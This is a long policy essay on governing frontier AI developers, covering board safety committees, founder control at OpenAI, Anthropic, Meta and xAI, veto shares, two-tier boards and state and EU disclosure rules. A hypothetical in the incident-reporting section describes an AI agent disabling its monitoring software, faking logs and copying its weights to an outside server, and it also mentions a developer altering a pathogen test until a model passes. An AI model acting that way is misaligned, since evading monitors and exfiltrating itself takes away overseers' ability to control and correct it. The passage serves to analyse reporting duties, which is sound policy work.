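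Some signatories could keep the promise without changing much. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia already have independent audit committees because they are listed, and could add AI safety to those committees' work. OpenAI already had a safety committee. Four weeks after the signing, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted that many developers had internal safety teams, but it named no board committee formed under the Accord. It also warned that the companies' promise to meet regularly and set standards might raise antitrust problems, since plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

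### Independent from whom?

A law that used the New York Stock Exchange's definition of independence would mostly exclude people with ties to management. A director fails the exchange's test if, in the last three years, he worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, apart from directors' fees. Owning even a large amount of stock does not disqualify him, because the exchange wants directors who will stand up to managers. A venture capitalist whose fund owns $5 billion of a developer could therefore count as independent, although he may have as much to gain from a release as the chief executive.

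Rule 10A-3 is stricter because it bars audit committee members from taking consulting fees from the company or being affiliated with it. But the rule presumes that someone who is not an executive and holds no more than 10% of the voting stock does not control the company. A 10% stake in a developer worth $100 billion could be worth $10 billion.

An executive of a cloud supplier can also qualify as independent. The exchange disqualifies a current employee of another business if that business's dealings with the company exceed $1 million or 2% of its own revenue, whichever is greater. For a cloud supplier with annual revenue of $300 billion, the limit is $6 billion, so one of its executives could pass this test while the developer was paying the supplier $5 billion a year. The board would still have to find that the relationship was not material. Numerical tests also don't measure personal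 loyalty, such as W.J. Rankin's to the family that ran Blue Bell.

An AI statute could exclude from the safety committee anyone with a substantial stake in the developer, and recent employees of the developer, its main investors or its main suppliers. It could also require the company to pay committee members in cash rather than stock. Governance advisers usually want directors to own stock so that they share the stockholders' interests, but a safety committee's job is largely to consider everyone else's interests. Many AI safety researchers have worked for a developer or taken research money from one, so a waiting period of two or three years, with published exceptions, would leave more candidates than a permanent ban.

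Research on ordinary companies gives little reason to think that independence alone improves a board. Bhagat and Black's *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002) studied more than 900 large American companies and found that unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but companies with more independent boards did not go on to perform better. Nguyen and Nielsen's *The Value of Independent Directors* (2010) reached a more favourable result by studying directors who died suddenly. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average when the director was independent, so investors apparently valued them.

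*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) may explain the mixed results. It studies companies that had to add outside directors under the rules that followed Enron's collapse, rather than companies that chose to. On average, performance barely changed. It improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business, for instance because many stock analysts covered it, and got worse where learning about the business was hard. A frontier developer is probably in the second group, because much of what matters about its models is known only to its staff.

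All three studies measured returns to stockholders, which a good safety committee might reduce. They still suggest that independent directors need expertise and information to be useful. Fan and Nguyen would require all three committee members to be AI safety experts, which would provide the expertise. A mixed committee might work better, with two members who can question the testers' methods and one who has run safety at an airline or a nuclear plant and knows how managers hide bad news.

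### What the committee can do

OpenAI first created a weak board safety committee, then strengthened it. In May 2024 its board formed a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to make recommendations to the full board. The members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive, whose work the committee would review. That September Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

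The agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025 strengthened the committee again. They made it a committee of the nonprofit that controls the business, with authority to halt a release even if the company considers the model ready. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not be a director of the for-profit company. Kolter told the Associated Press the next month that the committee's proceedings were confidential and he could not say whether it had ever stopped a release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the power changes decisions.

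A power to delay matters most when the rest of the board wants to launch. The objection is that a few specialists could impose large costs on a company without being responsible for its commercial survival. They may also be wrong, as OpenAI's directors may have been when they dismissed Altman. A statute could meet part of this objection by limiting each delay to, say, 90 days. The full board would then have to vote again to release the model and record why it disagreed with the committee. An attorney general investigating an accident could ask for that record.

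Managers might respond by calling a new model an update, or by showing it to the committee the day before launch. The statute should therefore define what counts as a release and start the committee's review period only when it has the testers' full report.

The committee also needs to reach staff without going through the chief executive. It should be able to question any tester in private, read internal safety discussions and order further tests. A formal right of access would have given OpenAI's old board a way to act on its doubts without firing Altman.

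The committee should set its own budget for advisers, as audit committees do under Rule 10A-3. A biosecurity laboratory might charge $2 million to repeat the pathogen tests. If the chief executive could refuse to pay, the committee would have to decide from the company's own results.

Committee members also need some protection from removal. In Delaware, a board normally appoints its committees and can change them by majority vote, so directors who disliked a committee's decision could add friendly experts to the board and have them replace the committee's members. To prevent this, a statute could give members fixed terms, allow removal only for misconduct or incapacity, and bar new members, for a set period, from lifting an existing delay. These protections would also make it harder to remove a lazy or incompetent member, so the terms should be short, perhaps three years.

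### Counting votes on a seven-seat board

Suppose the developer's board has two founders, a venture investor, an executive from its cloud supplier and three outside safety experts, who form the safety committee. Each director has one vote. Up to five of the seven could count as independent under the stock exchange's definition, but only the three experts have no financial interest in the release.

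If the two founders, the investor and the supplier's executive vote to release the model and the experts vote against, the board approves the release by four to three. Replacing the supplier's executive with another disinterested outsider would give the outsiders a majority if they all agreed. A company that wanted to keep every current director could instead add two outsiders, so that outsiders held five of nine seats.

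The table shows who could stop the release under different rules, and how long their decision would last.

| Rule | Who can stop the release | With no controlling founder | With a founder who holds 60% of stockholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee of three | Any four directors, so the experts need one ally | The decision lasts unless a director changes sides or stockholders replace one | The founder can replace directors alone |
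| Four disinterested directors out of seven | Those four, if they agree | As above | As above |
| Committee can delay, without job protection | Any two of the three experts | Four directors can change the committee's membership | The founder can remove the experts from the board |
| Committee can delay, with protected terms | Any two of the three experts | The delay lasts until it expires | The delay lasts until it expires, but the founder can choose the next members |

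The rows apply where stockholders can remove directors at any time, which is the usual rule in Delaware. Some companies divide their directors into groups with staggered terms, and stockholders can then normally remove them only for cause. A charter clause giving the founder extra votes as a director could also matter more than his 60%. If he had four votes and each of the other six directors had one, he could approve the release with the support of only two of them. The statute should therefore forbid weighted voting on safety decisions.

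The strongest rule in the table still lets the founder choose the members' successors. A nominating committee of other independent directors could propose successors, but a founder with 60% of the votes can reject its candidates. To close that gap, the law would have to give an outside body the right to elect some directors, as Anthropic's trust has, or require a separate supervisory board like those in some European countries.

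### Meta's directors and their founder

In October 2026, Zuckerberg held about 60.6% of Meta's votes and 13.4% of its shares, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. The company wanted to raise money for AI by selling non-voting shares, which would leave his control almost intact. He also wanted to sell some of his own shares without losing voting power. Three independent directors negotiated with him.

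The directors had some leverage, because in Delaware a board must approve a charter amendment before stockholders can adopt it. Approval by independent directors also helps protect a deal from lawsuits, and stockholders had sued over a similar plan that Meta abandoned in 2017. The directors proposed that Zuckerberg's special voting shares should become ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or gave up much of his stake, but he would not accept this.

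Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta deal explained* reports that by early September the three were discussing what to do, including resigning, if Zuckerberg would not change his position. He had repeatedly raised the possibility of leaving California, where Meta is based, and then told directors at a dinner that he would list his Palo Alto home for sale in four days. They reached a compromise within weeks. Zuckerberg kept control but agreed to remain a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions, and accepted limits on selling his new shares.

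On October 20, entities tied to Zuckerberg that held 56.1% of the votes approved the new charter by written consent. No other stockholder had to vote, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C Information Statement* (2026).

The directors were independent enough to object and won real concessions, but the founder could refuse any that threatened his control. A safety committee would probably have less leverage over a release, because the founder would not need its approval unless a statute required it. Its members' main threat would be to resign. Listed companies must already disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, and a statute could extend that rule to private developers.

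The Federal Trade Commission has already tried to protect a board committee from Zuckerberg. When it fined Facebook (now Meta) $5 billion for privacy violations in 2019, it also required the board to have an independent privacy committee. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and removing one would take a supermajority. In 2023 the commission alleged that the company had violated the order and that an outside assessor had found weaknesses in its privacy programme. Meta disputed the claims. If the claims were true, the committee's protections were not enough to make the company comply.

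### Risk committees at banks

Banking offers the closest test of a law that requires a specialist committee. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. The committee must have an independent chair and at least one member experienced in managing risk at large firms.

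In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues found that many large banks had risk committees before the law required them, and that setting one up did not reduce a bank's risk on average. They argue that the committees can still be useful, because a bank's stockholders may want it to take the right amount of risk rather than the least. At an AI developer, a safety committee whose duty was to the company might likewise help it understand the danger of a release without making it more cautious.

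Other studies suggest that the quality of risk management matters more than the existence of a committee. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli scored about 70 American bank holding companies on the seniority and pay of their chief risk officers and on the experience and activity of their risk committees. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board performed better in the same crisis. More conventional measures of good governance were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance. Careful banks may have been more likely to choose such arrangements, so neither study proves that a law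 imposing them would work.

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although its risk committee had met 18 times in 2022. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held managers accountable. The bank had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. When its models showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed the models' assumptions to make the risk look smaller. Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, and the review also faulted them for acting slowly.

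An AI developer could do much the same by changing its pathogen test until the model passed. A safety committee would be more likely to notice if the statute required the company to report every change to a test, along with the results under the old version. The statute should also require the company to fill the head of safety post promptly and to tell the committee if that person leaves.

### Boeing's safety committee

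Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, with a retired admiral as its first chair. The company appointed a chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. The settlement of the stockholders' lawsuit required the board to add another director with relevant expertise and gave staff an ombudsman they could bring concerns to.

In January 2024, more than four years after the committee began work, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without putting back four bolts, and that nobody had made the required record of its removal.

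Congress had ordered an expert panel before the accident, and the panel published its report the following month. It had examined over 4,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture, and some employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

The committee may have prevented other accidents, so one accident does not prove that it failed. But no report about the missing bolts could have reached the directors, because the record that should have prompted one did not exist. A safety committee at an AI developer would face the same problem if it saw only the reports that managers prepared. It would need to send its own people to watch tests, compare the raw results with the summaries and ask junior staff what the company had stopped recording.

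## Requiring a corporate form or an outside holder of control

Even a safety committee with protected terms depends on whoever elects its next members, and at Meta that is Mark Zuckerberg. A law could give this power to someone outside the company, such as a charity, a trust or a public official. It could also require a corporate form that obliges directors to consider the public's interests. OpenAI and Anthropic already have versions of both arrangements, so legislators can see how they work before copying them.

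### Who controls the developers in late 2026

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI proposed ending the charity's control in December 2024 but dropped the plan in May 2025 after outside pressure, according to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI developers on safety. When OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, the Foundation kept control and held shares worth about $130 billion, with a right to more shares if the company's valuation reaches a set level.

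The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. At the time of the restructuring, seven of the eight, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors was held mostly by those same directors.

The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained that the trust could elect one of five directors in 2023 and was due to elect three later. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and the trust now elects four of seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

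The founders control most of the decisions that the trust does not. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public offering, describes a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the share, and they decide its vote by majority. Any four of them can therefore outvote all the public investors combined, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

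The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the four directors it elects could if they agreed. In early October one of those four seats was empty. According to the forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's three directors could therefore have opposed a release and lost. A statute that lets an outside body fill board seats should also set a deadline for filling them.

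The trust can also lose its powers. Anthropic's original design had "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement. The charter in force in early October did not contain such a mechanism, and loops inferred that it was in the unpublished trust agreement. After the offering documents came out, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through a special class of shares, allotted almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity.

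If that reading is right, the override belongs partly to the people who defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. Employees who have pledged stock to charity gain less personally from a higher share price, although their charities would still gain. The founders may be more cautious than ordinary investors, but a check on management is weak if managers can help remove it.

The founders' control can end too. If fewer than three founders remain, for 90 days in a row, in the company that holds the Class F share, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports. The trust would probably be strongest at that point,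 which could be decades away.

Elon Musk's xAI started as an ordinary Nevada company in March 2023. It became a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a PBC, the next month and gave up that status in May 2024. A year later, it was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation, according to the Future of Life Institute. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Meta has always been an ordinary for-profit company.

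| Developer | Who chooses most of the directors | Who can take that power away |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The Foundation's own board, although state attorneys general could sue to stop it |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
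| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody without his consent |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without his consent |

### Requiring public benefit status

The mildest option is to require every frontier developer to be a public benefit corporation. OpenAI Group and Anthropic already are, so the rule would mainly affect Meta, Google and xAI.

Requiring public benefit corporation status would at least stop companies from dropping it when it became inconvenient, as xAI did. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of stockholders to drop the status, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter says otherwise. The board must propose the change first, so at Anthropic the trust's directors could block it.

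But the form does not affect who elects the board. Google could comply by moving its AI work into a PBC subsidiary and keeping all the shares. Google would then choose every director and be the only stockholder able to sue them for failing to consider the public.

The requirement has more effect at a listed company with many stockholders. Since Anthropic's listing, an investor with $2 million of its stock, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50, has been able to sue over how the directors balance these interests. A pension fund worried about pandemics could easily meet that threshold but would still find the case hard to win. PBC status is easy to require, but it has little effect unless someone outside management has a say over the board or can enforce the duty.

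### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

Public officials have already set some of the rules for OpenAI's board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so OpenAI needed both of them to accept its restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it, on conditions that included the safety committee's power to halt releases and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety questions.

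Under the terms, only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and the company also has the same mission as the Foundation. The chair of the safety committee may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance, and it promised California it would stay in the state.

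These terms are a useful model because they are specific and a public official can enforce them. An attorney general could quickly check whether the committee's chair had received the board papers. Their main weakness is that the two boards overlap. If the Foundation kept eight directors and only two came from outside the company's board, the other six could outvote them. A statute could require that most members of the controlling body have no seat on the board of the company it controls.

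The officials also had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity. They could not have demanded the same from Meta or Anthropic, which have never held charitable assets of this kind. Because the terms come from agreements, a later attorney general might agree to loosen them without a legislative vote.

A California bill took a more direct approach in early 2025. AB 501, by Assemblymember Diane Papan, sought to stop OpenAI's conversion by limiting nonprofit AI developers' ability to become for-profit companies. That April she replaced the entire text with provisions on aircraft liens. Later that year the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, a group critical of OpenAI, filed a proposed 2026 ballot measure to create a state board that would review such conversions, including recent ones. California requires more than half a million valid signatures to put such a measure before voters.

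Both proposals protect assets that donors gave to a charity, which is a good reason for a law but has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A rule against conversions would also discourage future founders from starting a charity, since they could never convert it later.

### A share with a veto

A legislature could instead require each developer to issue one special share to an outside holder. The share would carry no dividends or ordinary votes, but the company would need the holder's consent to take certain steps. These might include releasing a model that its testers consider dangerous, abolishing the safety committee, selling control of the company or transferring a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

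A veto over releases is narrower than the Anthropic trust's power, because the company could still run the rest of its business without the holder's approval. But a veto works faster. If the holder objected to the pathogen model, the release would stop, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their four directors or replace them, and new directors would need time to learn the facts.

Governments call this a golden share. Britain has long held one in each of the defence companies BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce to prevent foreign control. The United States took one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy it. The president can use it to block actions including plant closures and a move of the headquarters. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

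So the power works, at least when its holder wants to use it. But the U.S. Steel share came out of a national security review, and the administration used it to protect jobs. A president who held a similar share in an AI developer might block a release over the political slant of a chatbot's answers, or approve a dangerous release to get ahead of China.

Trustees with fixed terms would be harder to pressure than a president. The statute could have several bodies appoint them, such as a national academy, the state's attorney general and a panel of judges, and could let a court remove them only for misconduct or neglect. It should also specify what happens if they do not answer a company's request for consent. If silence counted as consent after 30 days, the trustees could not block a company by failing to meet, but a company could overwhelm them with requests. Limiting how many requests can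 be pending at once would help.

Existing stockholders would probably claim that the state had taken part of their property without compensation. A short list of safety vetoes would be easier to defend than a transfer of the right to elect directors, because investors would keep their profits and most of their votes.

### A second board

Harrison Carter's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a note in the *Brooklyn Law Review*, proposes a new kind of Delaware company, the Artificial Intelligence Corporation. It would have a management board and a separate technical oversight board, each with defined powers. The law would also set development gates, points at which work on a system may not continue without approval. Carter argues that voluntary structures such as Anthropic's trust cannot withstand the commercial pressure on developers.

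The model is the German stock corporation. Its management board runs the business and does not take orders. A supervisory board appoints the managers for terms of up to five years, monitors them and can dismiss them early only for good cause. Nobody may sit on both boards. The company must list the types of transaction that need the supervisory board's consent. If that board refuses consent, the managers can ask the stockholders to overrule it, which takes three-quarters of the votes cast.

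Under a version for AI, the management board could release the pathogen model only with the upper board's consent. The same requirement could cover starting a very large training run, first using a new model inside the company and weakening the safety framework in any way. The American version would have to drop the appeal to stockholders, because otherwise investors could approve the release after the upper board refused.

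German law would be a poor guide to who should sit on the supervisory board. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, the staff side has half the seats and stockholders elect the other half. The stockholders' side can choose the chair, who can break ties. This rule would apply to a company of Anthropic's size, about 5,300 people. But AI staff often own stock in their employer, so both halves of the board could gain from a model's release.

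A better upper board might have nine members, with three elected by stockholders, three elected by staff and three appointed by a public body for their knowledge of safety. If a release needed five votes, the stockholder and staff members could approve it six to three over the public members' objections. If it needed seven, all three public members could block it, but two alone could not. The company could still appoint its managers by a simple majority, so a dispute about safety would not leave it without a chief executive.

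Carter's abstract calls the German system "proven". The evidence on economic results is fairly reassuring. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended the requirement for employees to have a third of the seats in newly formed stock corporations but kept it for older ones. Companies that kept the employees' seats did not pay higher wages, and they invested more. Gorton and Schmid's findings in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm* (2004) were less favourable. Companies where employees had half the seats traded at a discount of about 31% to those where they had a third.

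Those studies examine employees' seats, not whether having two boards prevents harm to outsiders. Two German scandals suggest that a second board is not enough to prevent it. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and the scheme ran for years until American regulators exposed it in 2015. Its supervisory board included representatives of employees and of the state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder. Both groups had reasons to protect jobs and sales, much as an AI developer's staff might want a launch to go ahead.

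Wirecard, a payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its supervisory board had not uncovered the fraud despite years of press allegations. Germany responded in 2021 by requiring audit committees at listed companies and letting committee members seek information directly from senior staff below the management board. German experience suggests that large companies can operate with powers divided between two boards, but the supervisory board still needs its own access to information.

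A developer could avoid the new form by reincorporating outside Delaware, so the form would have to be a condition of a licence or part of a federal charter.

### The case against mission guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think such insulation is dangerous in itself. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, criticises "self-appointed mission guardians", people who decide how much profit a company should give up for a social goal but do not answer to its investors. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) summarises the argument.

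When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and largely choose its own members. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-controlled territories. Several American state pension funds sold their Unilever holdings, and Fried and Reiter say the dispute contributed to billions of dollars in lost market value. Unilever then transferred the rights needed to keep selling the products there, so the boycott failed. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because it hurt both the investors and the mission.

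Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which they say endangered investors' money and weakened the safety mission the directors were trying to protect. They think Anthropic's investors are safer because a supermajority can remove the guardians, which they call a "kill switch". They concede that this power may make the guardians less effective at protecting safety.

The critique is right that good intentions do not make directors competent. A board that chooses its own successors can also stray from its purpose for years before anyone notices, and the investors who lose money from its mistakes cannot vote it out. A law requiring such a board would make those mistakes harder to correct.

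But in both examples the guardians failed partly because they had too little power. Unilever could bypass the Ben & Jerry's board, and OpenAI's staff could reverse the dismissal within days. If either decision had held, the mission might have suffered less and investors more. Two cases are too few to show which is more common. The Ben & Jerry's dispute is also weak evidence about danger to outsiders, because the board was taking a political position and the product put nobody at risk.

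A decision can also be right even though it loses investors money. In the release example, delay costs stockholders money but spares other people a larger expected harm. Investors would see a guardian who delayed the release as a failure, even though the guardian would be doing what the law intended.

### Whether protected control helps in a race

Defenders of insulating control from investors argue that when developers are racing, someone investors cannot remove may be the only person inside a company able to stop a release. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident in its systems and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' share makes that promise more credible because public investors cannot vote them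 out for keeping it.

It also means that investors cannot vote them out for breaking it. But this does not protect the company from competitors. The trust already existed when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause in February 2026. thezvi takes the offering documents to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI.

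It also does not pay the company's bills. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within a year. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79 billion more from the offering, so it could meet those payments through a delay of several months. It might not be able to meet its commitments through a delay of several years, because most of them assume that the business keeps growing.

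A statute can improve on private arrangements because, like common licence conditions, it would also bind a developer's domestic rivals. However, the outside holders of control would have to apply similar standards. Otherwise, a developer with a cautious holder could still lose the market to another developer.

The statute could also answer much of Fried and Reiter's complaint about accountability. It could define the mission narrowly, as preventing severe harm to people outside the company, so guardians could not use a veto for other causes. They would have to give written reasons, and the company could ask a court to review a refusal within weeks. An official could seek to remove a guardian who ignored the evidence by blocking or approving everything. Investors would know these limits before they bought shares.

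This would make the guardian something close to a regulator inside one company. A state that already has a competent AI regulator could give that regulator the veto instead of creating trustees. Where no such regulator exists, a veto share held by public trustees is probably the best of these options, because it lets them block specific acts without putting them in charge of the whole business.

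## Requiring safety disclosure

Trustees with a veto over releases could use it sensibly only if the company told them about its pathogen tests. Regulators, investors and customers also need such information to make sensible decisions. Legislatures have so far done the most on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that frontier AI laws and bills in five states, including California, New York and Illinois, focus on published safety frameworks, as international rules do.

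The drafter of a disclosure rule has to decide what the company must reveal, to whom, when and in how much detail, and what it may withhold. In the pathogen example, the company might reveal the test result, its testing procedure or the name of the person who approved the release. It might tell the public, a regulator, its investors or its own board. Reporting a week before launch, rather than on launch day, gives someone time to object. A statement such as "We test for biological risks" is far less useful than the model's score, the score a trained biologist would get and a description of the safeguards that were switched on. The company has good reason to keep the test questions secret, because some of them would help an attacker.

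### What California and New York require

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside testers and protects unreleased models from theft. Two of the ten concern how the company makes decisions: "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" and "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

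SB 53 requires a developer to describe its internal governance practices but does not say what they must be. A developer could write that its chief executive approves every release after talking to the testers, and this would probably satisfy the law. The description need not mention the board. The only information that SB 53 expressly requires developers to give directors is a quarterly account of safety complaints that staff have made through an internal channel.

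New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's ten subjects almost word for word, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. New York officials could use their state's wording to reject the one-sentence answer about the chief executive.

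Both states require developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore drop a promise to pause, as long as it explained why. It could also leave the promise out of the legal document. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so a change to that policy does not necessarily trigger the legal duty to publish and justify it.

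A large developer must also publish a report on each new model, with summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the developer releases the model. In the example, the public could learn about the pathogen result the same morning it got access to the model.

Models that a company uses only internally need no public report. Instead, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, the developer can choose a different "reasonable" schedule by notifying the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, the responsible office within the Department of Financial Services must agree to the schedule.

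Only New York requires developers to disclose who owns them. A private developer must name everyone who holds 5% or more of it or did so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer must name only holders of 50% or more. The 50% threshold is odd because federal securities law already requires holders of more than 5% of a publicly traded company's voting shares to identify themselves, and a founder can control a company with a small economic stake. New York's law refers to a 50% "interest" and does not specify whether votes count, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have to name the founders' company, which controls most of the general vote through a single share.

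### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the EU's AI Office how it does so.

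The regulator receives more information under the code than under the American laws, though the public may receive less. Signatories send the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material.

It also says more about governance. A signatory must allocate responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, monitoring them and checking that the process works. Oversight belongs with the board in its supervisory role or another suitable independent body, and assigning it to a board risk committee is one way to comply. The model report has to explain how the company uses the model itself, including in developing and checking other models, according to the text quoted by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What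 Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

| Choice | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Framework, model reports, incidents and risks from internal use | The same, plus major owners | Framework, model reports, incidents and who is responsible for risk |
| To whom | The public for the framework and model reports, the state for the rest | The same | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary |
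| When | Model report by release; internal use every three months | The same, with ownership every two years | Model report by release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases |
| Detail | A description | A description "in detail" | Enough to justify the company's decision that the risk is acceptable |
| What may be withheld | Trade secrets and security information, with reasons | The same | Sensitive material in the public version |

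### One incident and three deadlines

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, March 3, 2027, engineers discover that an AI agent doing coding work inside their company has switched off part of the software that monitors it. The agent has faked the logs to hide this and copied its weights to a rented server, but nobody has been hurt. The agent runs on a model that the company also sells in California, New York and Europe.

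In both states, a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent's escape with its own weights probably qualifies. In Europe, such an escape counts as a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Regime | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 72 hours | Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. |
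| EU code | 5 days | Monday, March 8 |
| California | 15 days | Thursday, March 18 |

If the engineers thought the agent posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states would require them to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. If it had seriously disrupted a power grid, the European deadline would be two days.

When the reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or, if earlier, when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. If the engineers had seen only strange traffic on March 3 and understood it ten days later, a report to California might not be due until March 28, but New York could argue that they should have known earlier. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers also noticed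 unusual activity before they understood it.

The state definitions also have large gaps. If a foreign spy copied a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft in California or New York only if someone died or was injured, or if the theft fitted another part of the definition. The European code doesn't make reporting such a theft depend on death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so California's reporting duty probably depended on whether they had used deception against OpenAI's own controls. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would be closer to the European code. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that the bill has a 72-hour deadline and that three of its four triggers require no harm.

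### Disclosing how the company is run

An American safety framework may describe what a company tests for without disclosing how much it spends on safety or how often managers overrule the testers. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, wants to fill part of that gap with his Frontier AI Safety Act. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* reports that the bill would require large developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and submit to independent verification. The October 2026 report describes the bill as "introduced" in one place and yet to be introduced in another, but the legislature was between sessions, so it was probably still a proposal.

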